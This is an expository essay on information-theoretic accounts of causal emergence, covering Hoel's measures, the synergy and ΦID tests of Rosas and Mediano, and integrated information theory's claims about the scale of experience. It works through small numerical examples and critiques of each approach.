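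Merging the causes as well raises it from 0.25 to 1, with the same effects and weights, because the alternative changes. At the microscale, the alternative to a random state is usually one of the other six random states, which would have kept the system in the same group. At the macroscale, the alternative to the group is the fixed state, which has a different effect. The gain therefore doesn't come from the weights or the size term, and it matches List and Menzies's point about pain.

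A reductionist can still object that the analyst could have compared each microstate with the fixed state. Each of the seven would then score 1 for keeping the system in the group, so the group seems to have no power that its members lack. A defender can answer that this comparison already relies on the macroscale, because the analyst needs the grouping to know which alternatives to leave out. This is a reasonable defence of the macroscale as the right level at which to state what made the difference, but it does not show that the group brings about anything that the microstate does not.

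Readers of The Intrinsic Perspective raised a similar worry, asking whether a gain in CP is more than a better description. The reply was that the macroscale adds the error correction itself, which makes the gain a case of "non-mysterious irreducibility", like that of an XOR gate. One input alone gives no information about the gate's output, yet there is no mystery about how the two inputs together produce it. The comparison is limited because one input is only part of the cause of the gate's output, whereas a microstate is a complete description of the system. The macrostate therefore adds nothing that corresponds to the second input.

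All of these results come from small systems whose transition matrices the researchers wrote down themselves. Jansma and Hoel assume that the microscale is well defined and that its probabilities are known exactly, with no hidden influences. A neuroscientist studying a brain lacks this information and must estimate the probabilities from recordings, in which rare states hardly appear.

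## Emergence as information held only by the whole

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, built a theory of causal emergence that works from recordings of a system's parts, without a transition matrix. Hoel compares a macroscale with the complete microscale, whereas Rosas and colleagues compare a feature of the whole system, such as the centre of a flock of birds, with the parts taken one at a time. They call the feature causally emergent if it predicts something about the future that no single part predicts. A system can be causally emergent in this *synergy sense* but not in Hoel's *scale sense*, or the reverse. Rosas and colleagues hope the theory will help explain how mind relates to matter, and they and their co-workers have since applied it to brain recordings and mental phenomena.

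### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The theory uses *partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010. This method divides the information that several sources carry about a target into three kinds, depending on which sources supply it. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues' 2022 review of the approach, *Greater than the parts*, uses two eyes as an example. The colour of an object is *redundant* information, because either eye can supply it alone. Depth is *synergistic*, because it requires both eyes together. Information about anything so far to the left that only the left eye sees it is *unique* to that eye.

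For two sources, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and a target Y, the terms add up as follows:

$$I(X_1;Y) = Red + Un_1 \qquad I(X_2;Y) = Red + Un_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = Red + Un_1 + Un_2 + Syn$$

An XOR gate is the standard example of synergy. If both inputs are fair coins, either input alone carries no information about the output, but together they determine it and carry 1 bit. The redundant and unique terms must then be zero by the first two equations, so the whole bit is synergy.

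Most cases are less clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. With an AND gate, each input alone carries 0.31 bits about the output and both together carry 0.81. Researchers need a further rule to divide these amounts, and they have proposed several:

| Rule | Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs have no redundancy | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
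| Synergy is what one can learn from a variable that reveals nothing about either input alone | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Redundancy is the smaller of the two inputs' information | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |

Rosas and colleagues suggest the rule in the middle row for small systems. For the AND gate, the variable in question is whether the two inputs match. When working with data, they and their co-workers have mostly used the rule in the last row, *minimum mutual information*.

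### Decomposing information over time

To study a system that changes, one can treat its present parts as the sources and its next state as the target. But this lumps all the future parts together, so it doesn't show where the information goes. *Integrated information decomposition*, or ΦID, divides both ends. Information that is redundant, unique or synergistic now can be redundant, unique or synergistic a moment later, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms for a system of two parts. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, sort the terms into six groups:

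| Now | Next: redundant | Next: unique to part 1 | Next: unique to part 2 | Next: synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Storage | Erasure | Erasure | Upward causation |
| Unique to part 1 | Copy | Storage | Transfer | Upward causation |
| Unique to part 2 | Copy | Transfer | Storage | Upward causation |
| Synergistic | Downward causation | Downward causation | Downward causation | Storage |

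Ordinary information theory and partial information decomposition together give 15 equations for the 16 terms, so ΦID needs one more, which comes from a measure of information that is redundant both now and later. The number of terms also grows, from 16 with two parts to 324 with three and 27,556 with four. *DIPHINE* (2026) estimates the 16 terms with neural networks.

Mediano and colleagues tried the method on recordings of breathing and heart rate from 40 healthy people watching Disney's *Fantasia*. Physiologists already knew that breathing helps to predict the heartbeat more than the reverse. In the decomposition, this difference came mainly from information that was first synergistic and then unique to the heart. Pure transfer from one signal to the other did not differ significantly between the two directions. Mediano and colleagues call this effect downward causation, but here the term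 requires only that breathing and heart rate jointly predict something about the next heartbeat that neither predicts alone, not that anything acts on the heart from a higher level.

### Emergent features

The theory of emergence adds a feature, V, that an analyst computes from the state of the system at one moment. Rosas and colleagues call V *supervenient* if it gives no help in predicting the future to someone who already knows the complete state. They allow V to contain some random noise, so their definition is slightly looser than the philosophers' one. A feature can then be emergent in three ways:

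- V is *causally emergent* if it has information about the system's next state that no single part has.
- V exerts *downward causation* if it has such information about the next state of an individual part.
- V shows *causal decoupling* if it has information about its own next value that no single part has, either now or later.

These definitions are for emergence of order 1. For order k, the information must be missing from every group of k parts or fewer, so a higher order is harder to reach.

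Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about its next state. One can therefore ask whether a system has any emergent features without knowing what they are. The amount of this synergy, called the system's *emergence capacity*, divides exactly into a downward part and a decoupled part. The proof also shows that if any feature is emergent, the complete microstate is too. Emergence in this sense is thus a relation between a whole and its parts and does not require a coarser description.

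Rosas and colleagues explain how a feature V can add something to the parts even though the parts fix it completely. The parts together fix V at a given moment, but the emergent information concerns the future and is missing only from the parts taken separately. This is consistent, but weaker than Hoel's claim. By the data processing inequality, V can never predict the future better than the complete microstate. Kim's N was the whole neural state underlying a pain, and no feature of that state is emergent relative to the whole state.

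### Three practical tests

Calculating synergy directly takes a great deal of data, so Rosas and colleagues provide three shortcuts. With X<sub>j</sub> for part j, and a prime for the value at a later time, they are, for order 1:

$$\Psi = I(V;V') - \sum_j I(X_j;V')$$

$$\Delta = \max_j\Big(I(V;X'_j) - \sum_i I(X_i;X'_j)\Big)$$

$$\Gamma = \max_j I(V;X'_j)$$

Ψ is the information V provides about its own future, minus the sum of the information each part provides about V's future. Δ makes the same comparison for the future of each individual part and takes the largest result. Γ is the most information V provides about the future of any one part. If Ψ is positive, there is causal emergence, and if Δ is positive, there is downward causation. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, there is causal decoupling.

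Ψ works as a test because V can't carry more information about V′ than all the parts together do. Subtracting the information each part carries alone removes every redundant and unique term at least once, so any positive remainder must be synergy. But the subtraction often removes redundant terms several times, so Ψ can be negative even in a system with plenty of synergy. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for emergence.

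### A system that keeps its parity

The clearest case of causal decoupling is a system of two bits whose next state has the same *parity* as the present one and is otherwise random. Parity here means whether the two bits match:

| Present state | Next: 00 | Next: 11 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

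Suppose the system starts in each state equally often. The present parity then predicts the next parity perfectly, giving 1 bit of information. Neither bit alone provides any information about the next parity, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The parity provides no information about the next value of either bit, so Γ = 0. Rosas and colleagues describe a purely decoupled feature like this one as a "statistical ghost" that persists without affecting any individual part. In their version, the system keeps its parity with a probability below 1. At 0.9, Ψ falls to 0.53 bits, the same as for the machine that misrecorded one coin toss in ten.

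Hoel's measures give the same results for this system as for the earlier one with two groups of four states. EI is 1 bit both at the microscale and at the macroscale that records only parity, so there is no causal emergence under the 2013 theory. CP rises from 0.5 to 1 in the version based on determinism and specificity, and from 1/3 to 1 in the other.

The next table uses parity as V in four systems of two bits. In all of them, the starting states are equally likely:

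| System | Ψ | Δ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parity stays the same, and the rest is random | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The parity sets the first bit, and the second is random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The first bit sets the second, and the first is random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither bit ever changes | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first three rows are examples from Mediano and colleagues' 2025 paper. A common measure of integrated information, the information in the whole minus the information each part has about its own future, is 1 bit for all three. ΦID distinguishes them because each has a different single non-zero term. That term is synergistic storage when the parity persists, downward causation when the parity sets a bit, and transfer when one bit sets the other. In the second row, the parity is emergent because it controls the first bit, but Ψ is zero because the parity doesn't predict itself. A positive Ψ is therefore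 not necessary for emergence.

The last row is a problem for the theory. Two coins lying untouched on a table have a parity that lasts as long as they do. Neither coin reveals the parity alone, so Ψ is 1 and Γ is 0, and the coins pass the test for causal decoupling as fully as the parity-keeping system does. Yet the coins never interact, and their parity persists only because each of them does. A positive Ψ is therefore not evidence of a collective process, and an experimenter who wants such evidence needs to compare the result with what non-interacting parts would give. (The transition matrix of the two coins is a permutation, so neither EI nor CP can rise at any macroscale.)

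### Particles and flocks

Rosas and colleagues applied the tests to two systems that many people regard as typical cases of emergence. One was the Game of Life, on a 15-by-15 grid. They started each run with two patterns facing each other, each of which could be a glider, a larger moving pattern called a lightweight spaceship, or nothing. They then ran the rules for 1,000 steps, by which time the grid had usually settled. V recorded which of five categories of pattern were on the grid. The preprint of *Reconciling emergences* (2020) reports 50,000 runs.

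The patterns at the start carried 0.99 bits about the patterns at the end. Ψ was 0.58, so the 225 single cells together accounted for only 0.41 bits. Γ was 0.009, close to zero, and Rosas and colleagues conclude that the patterns may be causally decoupled from the cells. But the comparison is only with single cells, and a glider covers five. A group of five cells could often identify a glider, but a test against all such groups would have to cover about 4.6 billion.

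The other system was a simulation of ten birds that fly towards the centre of the flock, align with their neighbours and avoid the nearest one. V was the position of the flock's centre. Rosas and colleagues ran the simulation 25 times for 5,000 steps at each strength of avoidance. Ψ was positive at intermediate strengths, where flocks formed and broke up. With strong avoidance, the birds scattered and their centre was hard to predict. Without avoidance, the birds circled together and their centre was predictable, but so much of the information was common to all the birds that Ψ was negative.

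The problem of the two coins also applies to flocks. Suppose ten normally distributed quantities never influence one another, and each has a correlation of 0.9 between its present and next values. Their average then carries 1.20 bits of information about its own next value, while each quantity carries 0.06 bits about the average's next value. This makes Ψ 0.59 bits, about the size of the results for the Game of Life and for flocks, even though the ten quantities don't interact.

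### Correcting for redundancy

In a flock of ten, information that all the birds share enters the sum in Ψ ten times when it should enter once. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the surplus back in stages. The first stage adds 9 times the information that all ten parts share, and later stages correct for smaller groups, ending with an exact value for synergy. They repeated the flock simulation 20 times at each of three levels of avoidance, and then analysed six recordings of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a tank:

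| Group | Ψ, original | Ψ, first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds without avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Birds with intermediate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Birds with strong avoidance | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction shows that the original test missed emergence in the fish, which visibly swim as a school. The shared information is only about 0.11 bits, but Ψ had subtracted it nine extra times. Δ remained negative, at −1.10, so there was still no sign of downward causation.

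The improvement has a price. Ψ is valid whichever common measure of redundancy one prefers, but the corrected versions require a choice, and Sas and colleagues chose minimum mutual information. With that choice, the fully corrected Ψ reduces to a simple formula:

$$I(V;V') - \max_j I(X_j;V')$$

This is how much better V predicts its own future than the best single part does. An average usually has this advantage even when its members don't interact, because averaging cancels their noise. The full correction also changed the results for the flocks. Birds that circled rigidly now scored higher than those in loose flocks, and emergence fell steadily as avoidance rose. Sas and colleagues did not expect this, and advise testing more settings and kinds of movement before drawing a firm conclusion.

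### Choosing the redundancy measure, the feature and the parts

No measure of redundancy has every desirable property. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) re-examines an earlier proof that three requirements conflict: Williams and Beer's conditions, a rule that no term may be negative, and a rule that independent sources have no redundant information about the pair they form. Minimum mutual information breaks the last rule, since it gives the two coins 1 bit of redundancy, and hence 1 bit of synergy, although they are independent. With three or more sources, the terms can't always add up to the total information. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) describes two systems that agree on every term of the decomposition but differ in their total information.

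Mediano and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that no measure is best for every purpose. They compare choosing a measure to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, where researchers pick a starting assumption and then check whether the results hold under a different one. They ran this kind of check on 1,053 datasets from many fields, and a corrected measure of integrated information gave very similar rankings under two redundancy rules, with a correlation of 0.95. This is reassuring for practical use, but less helpful to someone who wants the amount of emergence to be a fact about the system, given that the synergy of an AND gate varies from 0.19 to 0.50 bits.

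Ψ, Δ and Γ avoid this choice but require a candidate for the emergent feature V. Researchers had known for decades which patterns to look for in the Game of Life, but nobody knows what V should be in a resting brain. Rosas and colleagues point out that any predictable series unrelated to the system also gives a positive Ψ. Without the requirement that V supervene on the system, a clock on the wall would count as an emergent feature of a flock of birds.

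The analyst must also decide what the parts are. The parity-keeping system can be described with two other bits, one for the parity and one for the value of the original first bit. The two new bits determine the old ones, so no information is lost. But parity is now a part, and it predicts its own future, so Ψ is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 and the synergy disappears. EI and CP don't change, because they depend only on the four states and the probabilities of moving between them.

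In their 2022 review, Mediano and colleagues argue that the result should depend on how the system is divided, because the theory is about wholes and parts. This is reasonable when the parts are natural units, such as birds, but less convincing for many recordings, where the equipment determines the parts. For example, each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of several sources in the brain, and Rosas and colleagues leave open how this mixing affects the results. They suggest that a system might have a stronger kind of emergence if it shows emergence under every reasonable division into parts.

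The review also answers an objection it attributes to Varley and Hoel's *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021), that the theory measures only prediction at the microscale and never properly compares it with a macroscale. Mediano and colleagues reply that V is a macroscopic variable and that the order k sets a scale, because emergence of order k involves interactions among at least k + 1 parts. This idea of scale differs from Hoel's, since an interaction among three neurons is of a higher order than one between two but need not be coarser.

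### Prediction and causation

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel distinguishes prediction from causation. By this standard, a Ψ calculated from recordings measures how well one variable predicts another, not whether it causes it. Rosas and colleagues say that causality in observational data means predictive ability, in the sense of the economist Clive Granger, for whom one series causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other.

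Mediano and colleagues respond in the review that the formulas need only the joint probabilities of present and future states, which can come from interventions as well as observation. If an experimenter sets the states, and a few further conditions hold, the results are causal in Pearl's sense. Mediano and colleagues add that correlations mislead because of unmeasured variables, and that Granger's and Pearl's approaches agree when all relevant variables are included.

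The first part of this answer is correct, and the calculation for the parity-keeping system relied on it by starting the system in every state equally often. The second part is too strong, because someone who only watched that system would always see the same parity. The parity would then have no entropy, and Ψ would be 0 even if the observer could see both bits. Hoel's unit that copies its own state has the same problem. An observer needs to measure the relevant variables and also see them vary.

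Rosas and colleagues object that giving every state equal weight, as Hoel does, may include transitions that never happen, especially in systems that settle into one of several patterns and stay there. Ψ calculated from recordings describes what the system actually does, but doesn't establish whether the relationships are causal.

### Decomposing effective information

*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, by Mingzhe Yang, Shuo Wang and Jiang Zhang, appeared in May 2026 and combines the two approaches. Yang, Wang and Zhang apply the decomposition to EI itself. Because the analyst sets all the states equally often, the parts are independent of one another, and they argue that no redundancy can then exist. Synergy becomes a plain subtraction:

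$$Syn = EI(\text{all parts} \to \text{target}) - \sum_j EI(\text{part } j \to \text{target})$$

This measure can't be negative in systems with a limited number of states, and it is based on interventions, which answers Hoel's criticism. It is 1 bit for the parity-keeping system and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the two coins, so unlike Ψ, it does not indicate emergence in parts that never interact.

Downward causation on a part is calculated by the same subtraction, with that part's next state as the target. Yang, Wang and Zhang divide it into the part's ability to respond to its surroundings and the synergy within the surroundings. Suppose the next value of bit 1 is the XOR of bit 3 with the AND of bits 1 and 2. The current state of the whole system determines this value, which gives 1 bit of information. Bit 3 alone accounts for 0.19 bits, which leaves 0.81 bits of downward causation. Of this, 0.5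 bits come from the way bit 1 and its surroundings combine, and 0.31 bits from the way bits 2 and 3 combine.

They also link synergy to coarse-graining, using a network of six elements in three pairs. At the microscale, the elements affect one another through combinations of AND and OR gates, and the network has 0.57 bits of synergy. If an analyst treats each pair as one unit, which is on when either element is on, each unit copies another. This grouping absorbs all the synergy, and EI rises from 2.43 to 3 bits. Absorbing synergy does not always raise EI, however. Describing the parity-keeping system by its parity alone removes 1 bit of synergy but leaves EI at 1 bit.

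The claim that independent parts have no redundancy depends on the choice of rule. It holds under the rule in the first row of the table for the AND gate, but minimum mutual information gives the same gate 0.31 bits of redundancy with independent inputs. Oddly, under the new rule a whole system can have synergistic information about one of its parts but none about the complete state that includes that part. Suppose the first of two bits becomes the XOR of both and the second stays as it is. The downward causation on the first bit is 1 bit. But the two bits together have 2 bits of information about the complete next state and each alone has 1, so the synergy towards that state is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Rosas and colleagues rule out such cases, since their tests assume that a more detailed target never has less synergy.

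Like Hoel's method, this one needs a transition matrix. When the matrix is unknown, Yang, Wang and Zhang train a neural network to predict the system's behavior and then intervene on the network, as they did with air-quality records from a group of monitoring stations. This analysis reveals the causal structure of the trained network, which matches the atmosphere's only as far as the network has learned it correctly.

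## Integrated information theory and the scale of experience

Researchers can calculate effective information, CP or Ψ for a gas or a gene network, and none of these measures implies anything about experience. Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), however, holds that a system is conscious if it has more integrated information (Φ) than any system that overlaps with it, including the same system described at another scale. If Φ in the brain peaks when the units are minicolumns, then under IIT minicolumns are the units of experience, and single neurons contribute to experience only as components of minicolumns.

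Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience and works back to physics. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) presents version 3.0 of the theory. They take every experience to be specific, in that it differs from other possible experiences in its own way. They also take it to be unified and to have definite borders and a definite grain in space and time. They turn each feature into a *postulate*, a requirement that a physical system must meet to be conscious. Unity becomes the requirement that cutting the system into parts makes a difference to it. Definite borders and grain become the *exclusion postulate*, which allows only one set of units at one scale.

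### What Φ adds to effective information

EI is an average over all of a system's states, whereas Φ describes a system in its current state. Φ covers causes as well as effects, and counts only the system's influence on itself, with everything outside held fixed. IIT's proponents call this the system's intrinsic perspective.

In IIT 3.0, the analyst starts with a group of one or more elements and works out how far its present state narrows down the previous and next states of the rest of the system. The analyst then replaces some of the group's connections with random noise, choosing the cut that changes the probabilities least, and measures that change. This gives one value for causes and one for effects, and the smaller is the group's φ ("small phi"). After doing this for every group, the analyst cuts the system as a whole, again choosing the cut that makes the least difference. Φ is the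 amount by which this cut changes the whole collection of causes, effects and φ values. If one part of a system influences the rest but the rest does not influence it, some cut changes nothing and Φ is zero.

### Where coarse-graining raises Φ

In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) searched small networks for the scale with the highest Φ. One of these networks, considered here with all its gates off, is the set of four noisy AND gates from the 2013 paper, in which two pairs feed each other and a gate turns on by mistake 30% of the time.

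At the macroscale, a pair is on only if both of its gates are. If one pair is off, the other must have been off a moment ago, whereas with noise in place of the connection the probability would be 0.5. The other pair will also be off next with probability 0.91, compared with 0.455 with noise. These shifts are 0.5 and 0.455, and φ is the smaller of the two, 0.455. A single gate constrains the past and future states of other gates much less. An off gate rules out only one of the four possible earlier states of its two inputs, and it raises the probability that a gate it feeds will be off from 0.525 to 0.7.

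| | One gate | One pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the probabilities of causes | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Shift in the probabilities of effects | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| φ | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Φ of the whole network | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The values of Φ match those in *Emergence (coarse-graining and blackboxing)*, a guide to PyPhi, the software that the group uses. The program tries every allowed coarse-graining of the four gates and finds none with a higher Φ.

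Aaronson's objection about weights applies here too. If the macrostates inherited their weights from the microstates, a pair would be on one time in four and its φ would be 0.23. That is half the published value but still more than the 0.17 of a single gate, so most, but not all, of the gain in φ depends on the weights.

The scale can also affect which elements belong to the conscious system. In another of the networks, all six gates form one system at the microscale, with a Φ of 0.17. At the best macroscale, Φ is 0.60, but the system contains only four of the gates. According to IIT, the other two are not part of whatever the network experiences.

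### Black boxes

Counting active elements suits a group of similar neurons, but the parts of a single neuron have different functions, so an average over its synapses, cell body and axon would not describe any of them. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, therefore extended the search to black boxes. The state of a black box is the state of its output element at the end of a longer time step, whatever the hidden elements are doing. Every hidden element must contribute to the output, and no element may belong to two boxes.

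Their simplest example is a noiseless system of three XOR gates, each receiving signals from the other two. The signals take one step to travel, which the microscale represents with six extra elements that copy what they receive. When all nine elements are off, Φ is 0.25. If each XOR gate and its two copying elements form a black box that updates every two steps, Φ is 1.875.

The φ values are 0.5 at both scales, and the gain comes from how the causes overlap. A copying element on its own has no effect on the XOR gate it feeds, because the gate's output depends entirely on the other input. At the microscale, only the three XOR gates have any φ, and each constrains only its own neighbours, so the least damaging cut affects one of them. At the macroscale, single boxes have no φ, but each pair does. The two boxes in a pair together determine the next state of the third and narrow down the previous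 state of all three. The pairs overlap, so any cut damages all of them.

EI gives the opposite result for this network. Over two steps, it is 5 bits at the microscale and 2 bits at the macroscale, because the black boxes discard most of the states. Tighter integration alone can therefore make Φ peak at the macroscale, without causal emergence in the sense of the 2013 theory.

### What a simulated agent causes

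Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, applied black-boxing to a simulated agent that plays a simple game. Blocks fall one at a time, and the agent must catch those 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those 4 or 5 units wide. It succeeds 97.7% of the time. At the macroscale, the agent has two sensors, three inner elements and two motors. Each inner element and each motor is a black box of 10 to 17 logic gates, and the agent has 72 elements at the microscale. Each macro time step spans four micro time steps.

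The 43 gates inside the three inner elements have a Φ of 0.032, while the three elements treated as black boxes have a Φ of 0.213. The least damaging cut severs the same connection in both cases. At the microscale it affects only the two gates at its ends, but at the macroscale it also disturbs what the inner elements do together. The sensors and motors are connected to the inner elements in one direction only, so any system that includes them has a Φ of zero. By IIT's criteria, the agent's border therefore encloses only its three inner elements, and its sensors and motors are part of its environment.

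To move left, the agent turns one motor on and leaves the other off. Albantakis and colleagues looked for the cause of this action with a related measure of how much more probable, in bits, an earlier event becomes once the later one is known. Each motor's output comes from an AND gate. If the gate is on, both of its inputs must have been on, which raises their probability from 1/4 to 1 and scores 2 bits. If the gate is off, the probability that a particular input was off rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which scores 0.42 bits. The two gates share no inputs, so nothing one step earlier explains why one was on *and* the other off. At the macroscale, the combination has its own cause, the states of one sensor and two inner elements, which scores 0.35 bits beyond the causes of its parts. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that "move left", as a single action, has a cause only at the macroscale.

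The comparison favours the macroscale because one large step covers four small ones, and the motors do share inputs four small steps back. When Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes backwards gate by gate, they found causal influence concentrated in the output gates of the three inner elements at every fourth step. Someone working only at the microscale could therefore find a common origin for the two motor states by looking further back. The macroscale cause also includes a sensor, which lies outside the agent's border, so even on this analysis the agent is only part of the cause of its own movement.

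### The exclusion postulate

A system can have several peaks of Φ. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi built a network of 55 NOR gates, which turn on only when all their inputs are off, and found three:

| Description of the network | Units | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Single NOR gates | 55 | 0.453 |
| Black boxes that act as AND or OR gates | 20 | 0.080 |
| Black boxes that follow the majority of their inputs | 5 | 2.333 |

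The many descriptions they tried between these three peaks had a Φ of zero. All three peaks are useful for understanding the network, but under the exclusion postulate only the five-unit description could be conscious. Hoel's second version of causal emergence gives a share of causation to every scale that adds something, whereas IIT gives all of it to one scale.

The main defence is that no unit should count twice. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) supposes that the units of human experience are minicolumns. Neurons, proteins and whole regions then cannot also be units of experience in the same tissue, or "their cause–effect power would be multiplied for free". IIT's proponents choose among the candidates by adding a principle of maximal existence, under which the candidate that actually exists is the one that exists the most. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) applies this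 principle to scale, so the "winning" grain is the one that makes the whole system most irreducible.

This is the least defended step in the theory. Kim had the same worry about double counting, and Block's reply to Kim works equally well here. Crediting both minicolumns and neurons with causal power is double counting only if the two have to share a fixed amount of causal work. Starting from experience doesn't help much either, since the fact that my experience has one definite grain doesn't imply that my brain has only one experience.

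IIT's proponents can reply that without exclusion, a brain would contain an enormous number of overlapping minds, one for every group of units with some Φ at any scale. The postulate also explains why a nation is not conscious although its citizens are, and why people see movement in a film but not the firing of their own neurons. The prospect of so many minds is a good reason to want some rule, but it does not show that exclusion is the right one, since nobody could detect a second experience in their own brain by introspection. The film example can be explained without the postulate, because an experience whose units are minicolumns would not include single neurons even if other experiences existed alongside it.

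### What can be a unit

If the scale with the highest Φ wins, an analyst could try to raise Φ by inventing convenient units. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, set out rules to prevent this, using the measure from IIT 4.0, φ<sub>s</sub>. This measures how much less strongly a system specifies its own most likely cause and effect after the least damaging cut. *Intrinsic units* are the units that give the conscious system its highest φ<sub>s</sub> while obeying these rules:

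- A unit's parts must form an integrated system, with a φ<sub>s</sub> above zero. Otherwise an analyst could make a unit out of things that never interact.
- The φ<sub>s</sub> of those parts together must be higher than that of any other system one could build from them. This excludes units made from nearly independent parts.
- A unit has exactly two states. With more, some of the microscale's power to tell states apart would count towards the macroscale.
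- Two units cannot share parts, or share the outside elements that carry their effects.

A unit does not have to score higher than the larger systems that contain it, because the requirement to be at a maximum applies to the whole conscious system. Units can differ in size and can be made of smaller macro units, as a minicolumn is made of neurons.

A four-element network shows how the second rule works. Each element has a strong connection to its horizontal neighbour, and Marshall, Findlay and colleagues varied the strength of the connections between vertical neighbours. With no vertical connection, a vertical pair has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0 and cannot be a unit. With a very weak connection, the pair has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.005, but it still cannot be a unit because a single element has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.024. The pair can be a unit only when the vertical connection is strong.

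#### The smallest example

The smallest system in which a macroscale wins has two elements. Each tends to turn on only if both were on a moment earlier:

| Own state | Neighbour's state | Probability of being on next |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.05 |
| On | Off | 0.05 |
| Off | On | 0.06 |
| On | On | 0.95 |

Suppose both elements are off. An element alone has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0, because while its neighbour is off, its current state doesn't affect its next one. The pair has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.005, because replacing a connection with noise lowers the chance that an element stays off only from 0.95 to 0.945. Since the pair's φ<sub>s</sub> is higher than that of either element, the pair can be a unit.

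Call this unit "on" when both elements are on and "off" otherwise. If it is off, it stays off with probability 0.997. If its influence on itself were replaced with noise, it would be off next with probability 0.547. Knowing that it is off now also makes it 91% probable that it was off before. The scores for effect and cause are then

$$0.997 \times \log_2\frac{0.997}{0.547} = 0.86 \qquad 0.91 \times \log_2\frac{0.997}{0.547} = 0.79$$

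The smaller one is the unit's φ<sub>s</sub>, which the paper gives as 0.788. The macroscale scores about 150 times as high as the microscale.

Much of this gap comes from a change in how cuts are made. In the work from 2018 and 2020, the analyst cut connections between microscale elements even when calculating Φ for a macroscale. Albantakis and colleagues explained that this stopped anyone from raising Φ by hiding weak connections inside a macro element. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues dropped this rule because it contradicted the idea that, from its own perspective, the system consists of macro units. In the two-element system, the weak link is now inside the macro unit and is not cut. The analyst cuts one weak connection at the microscale but removes all of the unit's influence on itself at the macroscale. If the analyst removed all of the influence at the microscale as well, the same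 formula would give about 0.26 there, and the macroscale value would still be higher by a factor of three.

The second rule is also relative. The weakly connected pair in the four-element network fails it with a score of 0.005, but the pair here passes with the same score because the elements of this system score zero on their own.

### Computers

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that a digital computer could behave exactly as a person does, and even faithfully simulate that person's brain, while experiencing next to nothing. Φ depends on how the machine's physical parts affect one another, not on what its program computes. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that the modular design of computers differs greatly from the densely interconnected cortex, but allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure like ours would be conscious. Since Φ can peak at a macroscale,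 the argument also requires that no way of grouping a computer's circuits into black boxes reproduces the brain's causal structure. The ban on overlapping boxes makes this more plausible. Without it, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi point out, one could describe any open physical system as carrying out any computation.

### Finding the peak in a brain

Nobody can search a brain for its highest Φ. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi analysed a model of cell division in yeast with only eight elements, and had to examine 124,176 black-box descriptions of it. They put the limit for a complete search at fewer than ten elements, unless a system has symmetries to exploit. The rules for intrinsic units make the search longer still. If a macro unit has n parts and its state depends on t time steps, the number of ways to define that state is

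$$2^{2^{tn}} - 2$$

For two parts and one step this is 14, and for four parts and two steps it is about 10<sup>77</sup>. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues give an example with units of the larger size, a system of eight elements grouped into two black boxes. They chose one sensible definition and obtained a φ<sub>s</sub> of 1.118, compared with 0.135 for the best system of single elements. This proves that the peak is not at the microscale, but does not establish where it is.

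They accept that in practice the theory can only guide guesses about the brain's units. There may be a shortcut. In nearly all the networks in the 2016 study, the best coarse-graining at each level lay on a single path to the overall peak, so a search could follow that path and ignore the rest. No one knows whether this holds for networks as large as a brain.

The difficulty weakens the evidence for the theory's claims about scale, though it does not make the theory false. Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, report that IIT predicts a grain of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues suggest about 30 milliseconds if the units are minicolumns, which fits estimates of how close together two stimuli must be to seem simultaneous. Neither figure can have come from calculating Φ for a whole brain. If researchers choose the grain to match what people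 perceive, the match does not test the theory.

The same paper makes the bolder prediction that a change in the timing or rate of a neuron's firing should not change experience at all unless it switches the state of a whole unit, even if it clearly affects the rest of the brain. An experiment could in principle refute this, but the experimenter would first need to know what the units are and which firing patterns count as "on".

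Another problem is that picking the maximum can lead to abrupt changes of scale. If two scales have almost the same Φ, a slight change in the brain could move consciousness from one to the other, and perhaps change its borders too, as in the network of six gates. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) gives an example with two imperfect AND gates whose noise can be adjusted. It uses a revised φ<sub>s</sub> that also takes account of whether a system has a range of alternative states available. The amount of noise determines whether the two gates or the single macro unit scores higher.

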